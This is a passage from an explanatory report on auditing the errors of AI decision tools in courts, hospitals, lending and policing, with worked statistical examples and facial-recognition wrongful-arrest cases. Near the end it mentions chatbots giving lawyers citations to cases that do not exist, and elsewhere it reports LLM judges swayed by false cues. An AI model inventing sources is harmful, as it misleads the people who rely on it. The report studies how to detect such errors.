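An authority's reversal is an opinion, though usually a careful one by people who have heard both sides. The absence of a reversal proves little. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) studies fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final say. Its data contain 5,902 judgments by the panels and only 191 by the Grand Chamber. Among cases before 2015, the panels found a violation in 87% and the Grand Chamber in 63%. The gap may only reflect which cases reach the Grand Chamber, but it makes it risky to assume that the Grand Chamber would have agreed with the judgments it never reviewed. The paper's model, trained on the panels' rulings, predicted later Grand Chamber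 cases no better than chance, although it was tested on only 34 of them.

Expert review ranks below a reversal because experts disagree even when they feel sure. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died in hospital, most of them after doctors withdrew life support. Three or four specialists separately estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In 48% of cases, they disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%, yet the typical specialist reported being very certain. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, so the review wasn't fully blinded.

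Elmer and colleagues included two checks that an auditor can copy. They added 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists, to test the specialists' estimates against known outcomes. They also showed the same specialists 34 cases again at least a year later to test whether their answers were consistent.

Agreement comes last because people and models can share a mistake. The four witnesses who picked Raymond Towler's photograph were all wrong. Language models trained on much the same text may also make the same errors.

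Which source ranks highest depends on what "wrong" means. If it means that a decision broke a rule, a ruling by the authority that interprets the rule ranks highest. If it means that a decision was unreasonable on the evidence, blinded expert review is usually the best source available, because neither a biopsy nor a later death can show what a competent doctor would have done.

Even a small error rate in the truth source can distort an audit. Suppose an AI tool gives wrong yes-or-no advice in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the truth source is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the tool. The truth source will contradict the tool in about 95 cases, nearly twice the real number of errors, and the tool will have been right in half of them. If the truth source is instead wrong on the same 50 cases as the tool, the audit will find no errors. An auditor should therefore worry most about mistakes that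 the truth source shares with the tool.

### When the proxy differs from the target

Auditors often can't observe the fact they care about (the target), so they use a measurable proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending and a manager's review as a proxy for job performance. An AI tool can predict the proxy well and the target badly. More data on the proxy won't reveal the gap, because the target is missing from the data.

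Auditors can look for a mismatch between a proxy and the outcome it stands for by scoring the same advice against several proxies. A child-welfare agency might compare a tool's risk scores with confirmed allegations, foster care placements and hospital admissions. If high scores correlate with only one of these, the tool may be predicting the agency's behavior rather than harm to children.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines that the tool predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be wrong. A perfect predictor of re-arrest would still give a low risk score to someone who re-offends without getting caught, and a high one to an innocent person whom the police will arrest. If the remaining errors are troubling, the auditor needs a better proxy, or at least an estimate of how far the proxy would have to differ from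 the target to overturn the audit's conclusion.

### When reviewers have seen the AI's output

A reviewer who knows what the AI advised may lean towards that advice. Language models can do the same when they act as reviewers, which matters because auditors may want them to read thousands of old files. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that models grading other models' work are influenced by earlier scores, even though the researchers had assigned low scores at random.

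A false cue can sway a judge model even when it has access to the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judge models checked whether an AI system had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had received a false cue from an earlier "expert" screening, and it failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99.

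To test whether the AI's output influences reviewers, an auditor can show it to a randomly chosen half of them and hide it from the rest. If those who see it agree with the AI more often, the difference measures its influence. Deleting the field that holds the AI's score may not be enough to hide it, since a doctor may have copied the score into the notes.

### When advice changes the outcome it predicted

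van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It builds a tool to predict who will live for six months, and treats only those with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

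An audit could miss this because the tool's discrimination score, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, can rise even as more patients die. Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing ones survived six months, and the tool predicted exactly these rates. After the change, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 25%. With equal numbers in each group, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

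One clue is that the tool has lost calibration, since it predicted 40% survival in a group where only 25% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a tool stays calibrated after a hospital adopts it only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only where that doesn't affect the outcome. But a tool can also lose calibration by helping patients. If doctors treat everyone whom a tool rates at high risk of a heart attack, the treatment will prevent many heart attacks, and the tool's useful warnings will look like false alarms.

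Accuracy figures alone therefore can't show whether advice helped or harmed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for evaluating such tools as interventions, by what happens to people when an institution uses them. The clearest evidence comes from giving the tool to some decision-makers and not others, ideally at random, and comparing the outcomes of their decisions.

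Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to learn the truth. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient's death doesn't show that they were right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examined 2,676 cardiac-arrest patients. For 62% of them, the outcome was unknowable for this reason. The study filled in the missing outcomes in ten different ways and trained models on each resulting dataset. The models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for about a fifth of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

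An auditor should not count such decisions as correct. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose two separate scores: accuracy for patients whose outcome is known, and agreement with experts' estimates for the rest. They treat the estimates as informed guesses, not ground truth.

### When coding depends on judgement

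Somebody still has to label each file, for example as "error" or "no error", and careful people can disagree about the label. The National Institute of Justice found 24 DNA exonerations in which the Innocence Project listed faulty forensic evidence as a factor and the National Registry of Exonerations did not. One was Towler's case, for which the Innocence Project's website did not describe any forensic error.

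The remedy is to write the coding rules before opening the files, have two people code a sample separately, and measure their agreement, commonly with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the study of trainee doctors, two experienced doctors sorted the supervisors' written comments. They had agreed on rules and practised together, yet their kappa values ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, and they met again to settle their differences before continuing. If disagreements remain, the auditor can calculate the error rate under each person's coding and publish both figures.

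## Estimating the error rate when only some cases can be checked

Even with a good truth source and clear coding rules, an auditor can rarely check every decision, and the checked cases usually differ from the rest because of selection effects. Auditors can often correct for this difference, but most corrections rely on an assumption about the unchecked cases.

### How checked cases come to differ from the rest

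A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant before trial. Lenders learn about repayment only from the loans they make, and employers learn about job performance only from the people they hire. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using the machine-learning term "label" for a recorded outcome.

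D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a student, while advising a company that made very small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, the repayment record showed which of them was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

Selective labels hide one kind of error. An audit can count the released defendants who skipped court, but not the jailed defendants who would have turned up, so it cannot detect needless detention. Selective labels also distort estimates of risk. Judges notice things that the data omit, such as a relative who comes to court to vouch for the defendant. If they read these signs well, the people they jail are riskier than released people with the same record. An auditor who assumes that the two groups would behave alike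 will then underestimate the risk of a more lenient policy. If judges misread the signs, the auditor will overestimate that risk. In hiring, measuring performance only for the people hired also weakens the measured link between test scores and job performance, a problem psychologists call range restriction.

Measures of fairness can fail in the same way. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, requires that qualified people in different groups have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of creditworthy men and 50% of creditworthy women. An audit of only the accepted applicants finds no gap, because the acceptance rate among them is 100% for both sexes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that, by this standard, the gap among accepted people is zero whatever the true gap is.

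Retraining a tool on the cases it accepted can make its errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's model accepts one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, and refuses the other, so the lender never sees evidence that the refused applicants would have repaid. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining raises the model's predicted chance of repayment for that type as far as it can go. The model has a single setting, which moves its predictions for the two types in opposite directions, so retraining also lowers its prediction for the refused type as far as it can go.

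Verification bias arises when the advice affects which cases get checked. A hospital may biopsy most patients whose scans its software flags and send most others home. Most of the cancers the software missed then go undiscovered, so measured sensitivity is too high. Measured specificity is too low because the biopsies reveal the false alarms, while few of the healthy patients with clear scans are counted.

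Some studies check everyone but use a weaker test on the patients with clear scans. In one study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and the researchers relied on later follow-up for the other 74. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better test for flagged patients than for the rest makes the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity too high. For example, a clot that follow-up misses counts as a correct all-clear.

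Checks that begin with a complaint or an appeal mostly reach decisions that hurt somebody who was able to object. Like the list of exonerees, these checks therefore tend to miss errors in people's favour. For errors against people, the direction of the bias depends on the denominator. Suppose a benefits office refuses 5,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and 40 win. The 40% success rate is probably higher than the error rate among all refusals, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. Dividing 40 by 5,000 gives 0.8%, which is probably too low, because it counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly refused.

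Losing evidence doesn't bias the estimated error rate if the loss is unrelated to whether the decisions were right, though it leaves the auditor with fewer cases. But if an organisation keeps full files only for disputed decisions, the error rate in those files will be higher than the rate across all its decisions. The surviving files will understate the error rate if the most careless staff also keep the worst records.

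Some errors leave no sign that would prompt a check. An employer doesn't hear about a rejected applicant who thrives at another company. A patient with a missed tumour may die of something else, and hospitals now perform few autopsies. Counting only the errors that happen to be noticed therefore underestimates the total. Missed cases are undercounted most, so sensitivity again looks better than it is.

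### Correcting for verification bias

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 as positive. A hospital then checks most of the flagged cases and a few of the others.

| | Checked and positive | Checked and negative | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 450 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 441 | 8,550 | 9,000 |

The hospital checked 90% of the flagged cases but only 5% of the others, so sensitivity and specificity calculated from the checked cases alone are distorted. Among those cases, the system flagged 450 of the 459 positives, for an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and left 441 of the 891 negatives unflagged, for an apparent specificity of 49.5%. An auditor using only these figures would think the system misses almost nothing and raises far too many false alarms.

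The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, applies the rate found among the checked cases in each group to the whole group. Half of the checked flagged cases were positive, which implies 500 positives among all 1,000 flagged cases. Two percent of the checked unflagged cases were positive, which implies 180 positives among all 9,000 unflagged cases.

Corrected sensitivity = 500 ÷ (500 + 180) = 73.5%

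Corrected specificity = 8,820 ÷ (8,820 + 500) = 94.6%

The system now appears to miss more than a quarter of the positives and to raise few false alarms for a caseload this large. The overall error rate changes even more. The system was wrong in 459 of the 1,350 checked cases (34%), but in an estimated 680 of all 10,000 (6.8%). The rate among checked cases is higher because flags were often wrong, and flagged cases made up two-thirds of the checks but only a tenth of the caseload.

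The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the nine positives among the unflagged cases, because each stands for 20 patients. If the hospital had checked a different 450 unflagged patients, it could easily have found five positives or 15. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% rate runs from about 0.9% to 3.8%, so the corrected sensitivity could be from about 60% to 86%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable the correction can be. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The screening test's true discrimination score was 0.75, but the corrected scores usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of just 100 patients,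 all given the definitive test, would have been about as precise.

Published studies have the same weakness. A study of 435 women reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test for a virus that causes cervical cancer. It found no missed cases among the women who received the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases, and adding or removing seven or eight would have moved its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three points. The number of missed cases found therefore matters more to the stability of the estimate than the number of patients.

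The correction also assumes that, within each group, the choice of whom to check had nothing to do with who was really positive. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a prostate cancer study in which this assumption is very doubtful. Each of 403 men had a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy. The correction has to treat his result as typical of the other 220, although he had the biopsy because separate detection software had marked a suspicious area on his scan.

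Doctors often have reasons of this kind. In the worked example, they may have checked some unflagged patients because they felt a lump or knew of a family history. The 450 patients they checked would then be more likely to have the disease than the 8,550 they didn't check. Suppose only 0.5% of those 8,550 are positive. That adds about 43 missed cases to the nine already found, for a total of 52. Sensitivity is then 500 ÷ 552, or about 91%. The 1,350 checked cases are equally consistent with a sensitivity of 91% and one of 73.5%, so the auditor needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

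### Weighting by the chance of a check

Inverse probability weighting, the method behind Virginia's 11.6% estimate, extends the Begg–Greenes idea to more than one characteristic. It weights each checked case by 1 divided by its probability of being checked. In the worked example, each checked flagged case counts as 1.11 cases and each checked unflagged case counts as 20, which gives the same result as before.

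With fuller records, the probability can also depend on age, symptoms, the hospital or the doctor. The AI's exact score is worth including too, because patients who score just below the threshold are probably more likely than patients with very low scores both to have the disease and to get a second look. If so, treating all unflagged patients alike would give too much weight to the riskier ones.

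Weighting works only if the records contain every reason for checking a case that is also correlated with the true answer. If a doctor orders a biopsy because the patient looks ill but doesn't record that reason, the weights cannot account for it.

Every type of case must also have had a real chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition often fails when human experts decide which outcomes become visible. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, the auditor has no outcomes for released murder suspects that could be weighted to represent those who were detained. The auditor can still give an estimate for the other defendants, but has to say whom it leaves out.

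The estimate is also unreliable when the chance of a check is very small. If the hospital checks one in 500 low-risk patients, each positive among them counts as 500 cases, so a single biopsy can change the result of the whole audit. Auditors should therefore publish the largest weights with the estimate, so readers can see how much it depends on a few cases.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

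If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so auditors can observe outcomes that they could not have observed under the strict judge. Unlike weighting, this approach can work even when judges act on information that nobody recorded.

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into contraction, a method for testing software. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 63 fail to appear. The auditor runs the tool on the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and imagines jailing the 200 it rates riskiest. That leaves 700 released, the same number as the strict judge released. If 60 of the 108 failures were among those 200, only 48 remain, so the tool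 did better than the strict judge, who had 63. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the auditor only moves people from release to jail.

The result still reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the tool's, because the 100 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout the comparison. Contraction also can't be used to evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

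*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City, is the best-known use of variation among judges. The researchers trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Judges may care more about some crimes than others, or about racial inequality, so the researchers checked those outcomes too. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

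Those figures describe a simulated policy in which the model's ranking determines who goes to jail. They don't show what would happen if judges saw the model's scores and could ignore them. A judge who departs from the model also isn't necessarily mistaken, and may have other aims or better information. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York City judges with a method that allows for both possibilities. He estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

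Researchers also use differences between judges to estimate the failure rate among people whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would jail. In the example above, the lenient judge released 200 more people and had 45 more failures to appear. If the strict judge would jail everyone whom the lenient judge jails, plus 200 others, then 45 of those 200, or 22.5%, would fail to appear. This condition, called monotonicity, requires judges to agree on who is riskier and differ only in how strict they are.

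Real judges also differ in skill, which can break the condition. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which each judge hears 1,000 cases, 600 against negligent people and 400 against careful ones. The first judge holds 240 more of the negligent people liable than the second does, and 160 fewer of the careful ones. Because these differences partly cancel, the first judge finds 590 people liable and the second finds 510, so the first looks only slightly stricter. A researcher who treated the gap of 80 as a simple difference in strictness would draw false conclusions about the effect of a liability ruling.

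The approach can work outside courts if cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random, as when patients see whichever doctor is on shift. The auditor needs to know who decided each case and how cases reached that person. If a hospital sends its hardest cases to its most cautious doctor, that doctor's patients will have more disease for reasons unrelated to caution, and the comparison fails.

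### Setting bounds when no method gives one answer

When no assumption is safe enough to justify a single estimate of the error rate, the auditor can report a range that contains the true rate under weaker assumptions, or without any.

With no assumptions about the unchecked cases in the worked example, sensitivity could be anywhere from 5% to 98.4%, which is too wide a range to be useful. It would be 5% if all 8,550 unchecked, unflagged cases were positive and the 100 unchecked, flagged ones were negative, and 98.4% if the reverse were true.

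Random assignment of cases can narrow such a range without requiring monotonicity. The lenient judge in the earlier example saw 108 failures among 1,000 defendants and jailed 100 others, who might or might not have failed if released. If all 1,000 had gone free, the failure rate would have been between 10.8% and 20.8%. The strict judge's cases give a range of 6.3% to 36.3%. Because cases were assigned randomly, both ranges describe the same kind of defendants. Apart from sampling error, the true rate must lie in both, so the auditor can use the narrower one.

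*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets out a general method that includes this approach and several others. In one version, the auditor states, as a multiple, how far the unchecked cases might differ from similar checked ones. The next table applies this to the 8,550 unchecked, unflagged cases in the worked example and keeps the estimate of 500 positives among the flagged cases.

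| Rate among unchecked, unflagged cases, compared with checked ones | Missed positives | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter (0.5%) | 52 | 91% |
| Half (1%) | 95 | 84% |
| The same (2%) | 180 | 73.5% |
| Double (4%) | 351 | 59% |

An auditor who assumes that the two rates differ by at most a factor of two can report that sensitivity is between 59% and 84%, before allowing for chance. Specificity stays between 94% and 95% in every row because negatives far outnumber positives among the unflagged cases. The unchecked cases therefore create much more uncertainty about missed positives than about false alarms.

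Auditors can also work backwards and calculate how different the unchecked cases would have to be from the checked ones to overturn a conclusion. In the worked example, sensitivity would fall below 50% only if the unflagged cases that weren't checked were positive almost three times as often as those that were. People who know how the hospital chose patients for biopsy can then judge whether that difference is plausible.

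Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. If similar applicants without a loan would have defaulted at the same rate, the credit score the researchers tested had a discrimination score of 0.637. If the applicants without a loan might have been up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the discrimination score could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

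A more robust conclusion was that the credit score made larger errors for applicants with below-median incomes, with an average squared error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the rest. This gap remained unless applicants without a loan could have been at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one. The bank's loan officers may be able to judge whether a difference that large is realistic, which is much easier than judging what each refused applicant would have done.

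A proxy that exists for everyone can also limit the range. Suppose 6% of the applicants a bank refused later defaulted on a credit card. For 90% of the applicants who received a loan, the card and the loan had the same outcome. The key assumption is that this agreement rate also holds for refused applicants, so the two outcomes would differ for 10% of them. Between 4% and 16% of refused applicants would then have defaulted on the loan. The rate is 16% if the whole 10% would have defaulted only on the loan. It is 4% if all 6% who defaulted on a card would have repaid the loan and another 4% would have defaulted only on the loan.

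The bounds on two tools' error rates can overlap even when one tool has the lower error rate whatever the missing outcomes are, because both tools face the same missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this to study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm using the same information can improve accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without doing worse on another of these three measures. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by how equally the two groups receive each decision. They test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less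 fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their results are theoretical so far, and they are still developing the software and applications to real data.

A randomised trial can give an exact comparison, apart from chance, between the error rates of people who decide with AI advice and people who decide without it, as D'Amour explains in discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and 1,000 to officers who see AI advice. The officers working alone approve 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 default. The officers with AI approve 620, of which 570 are repaid and 50 default. Because applicants were assigned randomly, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with AI approved 30 more of those people, so they wrongly refused about 30 fewer. They also approved 10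 fewer loans that defaulted, so they made about 40 fewer errors in total. The lender can calculate this difference without knowing how many good applicants either group of officers refused.

The trial cannot show how the AI would perform alone. If the AI would have approved 80 applicants whom the officers refused, we don't know how many of them would have repaid. On those applicants, the AI would have made 80 fewer errors than the officers if all would have repaid, and 80 more if all would have defaulted. Results from both groups of officers can narrow this range but cannot remove the uncertainty. The method also assumes that an applicant's chance of repaying doesn't depend on whether the AI took part in the decision.

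### Checking a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of all decisions, regardless of what the AI advised or whether anyone complained. The checked cases then differ from the rest only by chance, and the auditor doesn't have to guess why some were checked. Day and colleagues recommend a version of this for medical screening, in which a random share of patients with negative results also get the definitive test.

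A fairly small sample can rule out a high error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives approximately this upper limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The table gives the upper limit when the auditor finds a few errors.

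| Errors found | 300 cases checked | 1,000 cases checked | 3,000 cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

These limits depend on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, unless the sample is a large part of that total. A hospital with a million scans needs to check about as many as one with 10,000.

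An error rate of 1% among unflagged cases can still mean many missed positives if the condition is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random cases from the 9,000 unflagged ones in the worked example and finds no positives. Up to about 1% of the 9,000, or 90 cases, could still be positive. With 500 true positives among the flagged cases, sensitivity could be as low as about 85%, which may not be good enough.

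Measuring sensitivity takes more checks than ruling out a disastrous error rate. If 2% of the unflagged cases are positive, a sample of 300 will contain about six, and the resulting estimate of sensitivity could plausibly range from 56% to 88%. Narrowing this to between 69% and 79% would take roughly 2,300 checks. The auditor can reduce the number of checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among scores just below the threshold, and weighting the results. Because the auditor sets each case's chance of selection, the weights are known exactly, and no unrecorded factor can influence which cases are checked. Every case still needs some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores.

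For selective labels, drawing a random sample of old files isn't enough, because the missing outcomes never happened. The decision-maker has to decide a few cases differently. A lender can approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, and accept some defaults in order to learn how often such applicants repay. An employer can interview or hire some applicants whom the software ranked low. Courts have much less room to do this, because randomly releasing dangerous defendants could get someone hurt, and jailing safe ones that way would be unjust. Hospitals face a milder version of the problem. A biopsy carries risks for a patient with no sign of disease, so they may have to use a safer but less accurate test and allow for its errors.

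Missing answers can also make a random sample less useful. Suppose the auditor draws 300 cases, gets answers for 270 and finds no errors among them. The auditor should pursue the other 30 as far as possible and report how many remain unresolved. Replacing them with cases that are easier to check would bias the sample towards cases with good records and cooperative people. If all 30 missing cases were errors, the error rate in the sample would be 10%, far above the 1% upper limit that the sample size alone suggests.

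## Checking AI advice in policing and courts

Police and courts seldom check a random sample of the AI advice they receive. Most known errors were found because someone had a reason to look, for example because a suspect had an alibi or a judge couldn't find a case that a lawyer had cited. The evidence that can expose an error, and the time it takes to appear, vary widely by use.

### Facial recognition arrests

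Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. It returns a list of similar-looking people, often with a similarity score for each. At most one of them is the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong. The score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person.

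In August 2024 a deputy arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. A sergeant had run images of the culprit through facial recognition and reported that Dillon was a "93% match". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is helping Dillon sue. According to its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the restaurant's manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, and number-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county. Dillon had told the investigating officer that he had never been to the city and that he had a long scar on his face. The officer allegedly left all of this out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

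The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran that search, also ran one that led police to suspect Jalil Richardson of selling a stolen car. Action News Jax reports that the software gave an 85% match. Two witnesses who had spent about half an hour with the seller then picked out Richardson's photograph. He spent more than 50 days in jail, or nearly three months by the ACLU's account, before his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office disputes that the software was the deciding factor.

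The two witnesses' choice depended partly on the match it seemed to confirm. A photo line-up surrounds the suspect with "fillers", innocent people who resemble the suspect. If software picked the suspect for looking like the culprit, the suspect will usually look more like the culprit than any filler, so an honest witness will tend to choose that photograph. According to the ACLU, more than half of the known wrongful arrests involved line-ups of this kind. An auditor therefore can't use a witness's identification to confirm a match, and needs evidence that could not have been influenced by the software.

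Alibis and physical traces can provide ground truth. The table adds four cases from two Washington Post investigations, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) and *Arrested by AI* (2025).

| Person arrested | Later evidence | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson | Timesheets from his job | He was in another state |
| Randal Quran Reid | A mole on his face that the culprit lacked | The images showed two different men |
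| Nijeer Parks | DNA and fingerprints from the scene | The traces pointed to another suspect |
| Christopher Gatlin | A judge's ruling that excluded the only identification | The prosecution had no evidence left |
| Jason Vernau | A bank's mistake in choosing which video to send | He was the man in the video, but he had cashed a legitimate cheque |

Dropped charges are a weaker source of ground truth than a proven alibi. Gatlin thinks he was at home on the day of the assault, but police first approached him eight months later and he has nothing to prove it. Clearing his name took more than two years, and prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, without anyone showing who the attacker was. An auditor should count such cases separately from proven alibis. Vernau's arrest belongs in a third category, because the software identified the right face but the police still arrested an innocent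 man.

By June 2026 the United States had 15 known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio is probably another, since his name doesn't appear in Dillon's complaint or among the 14 people listed in Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (ACLU, April 2026). Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, holding that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

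The count also lags behind events. In Dillon's complaint, the ACLU gives the months of arrest and first public report for 12 other people. The gap ranges from two months to almost five years, with a median between nine and ten months, so many wrongful arrests from 2026 are probably still unknown.

### What the count of arrests leaves out

Nobody knows how many arrests have been based on facial recognition, so the 15 or 16 wrongful ones can't be turned into an error rate. The Washington Post found that few police departments keep records of their searches. In early 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. One Florida department tells its officers not to document facial recognition leads in written reports. In the affidavit against Reid, a detective attributed the identification to "a credible source". Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months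 in jail over bank frauds in Maryland after an unidentified member of an email list for police and private investigators ran the search. Even a complete set of police logs might not include that search.

Miami is an exception, because its police have logged their searches since 2020. The Washington Post counted 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in 16 of those arrested learned that police had used the software. An auditor could draw a random sample of the 186 arrests and look for alibis, video and physical evidence in each case. The auditor would first have to exclude searches that police ran for other reasons, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. Local prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases when the Post raised them.

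Even a full review of those arrests would find only some of the software's errors. It would miss innocent people whom police investigated because of a match but never arrested, and searches that failed to find a culprit who was in the database.

A guilty plea usually ends any inquiry. Police in New Jersey arrested Francisco Arteaga for a 2019 armed robbery after New York police ran a facial recognition search for them. He spent four years in jail awaiting trial, then pleaded guilty to a reduced charge. He maintains his innocence and says he pleaded guilty to get back to his two children. A tally of convictions would count his case as a success for the software, though nobody has established whether the software identified the right man. In Florence, where police arrested Osorio, the Post found four arrests in which officers had no independent evidence for the match. One of the four people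 pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open in January 2025.

Expungement, the legal removal of an arrest from someone's record, is a proper remedy for a wrongly accused person, but it also deletes the cases in which the software is most likely to have been wrong. Dillon waited nearly a year for his. An auditor who searches court files a few years later will find the convictions but few of the dropped charges. The deletion can also be incomplete. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on an innocent man in Jacksonville whose police report remained after a judge ordered the case expunged.

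The people who clear themselves also have better means of proving their innocence than most. Five of the ACLU's 15 cases involve people who lived far from the crimes: Dillon, Richardson, Reid, Williams and Angela Lipps. Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail after a match by police in North Dakota (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Searching a large database may well produce more matches to distant strangers, but distance also makes innocence easy to prove. Somebody who lives near the crime and was at home alone may have no alibi, and their wrongful arrest is likely to stay unknown.

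### Invented citations and misread cases

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases may receive one that doesn't exist. Anyone can check this in minutes by searching published law reports, which are a nearly ideal source of ground truth for auditors because they are quick to use, inexpensive and independent.

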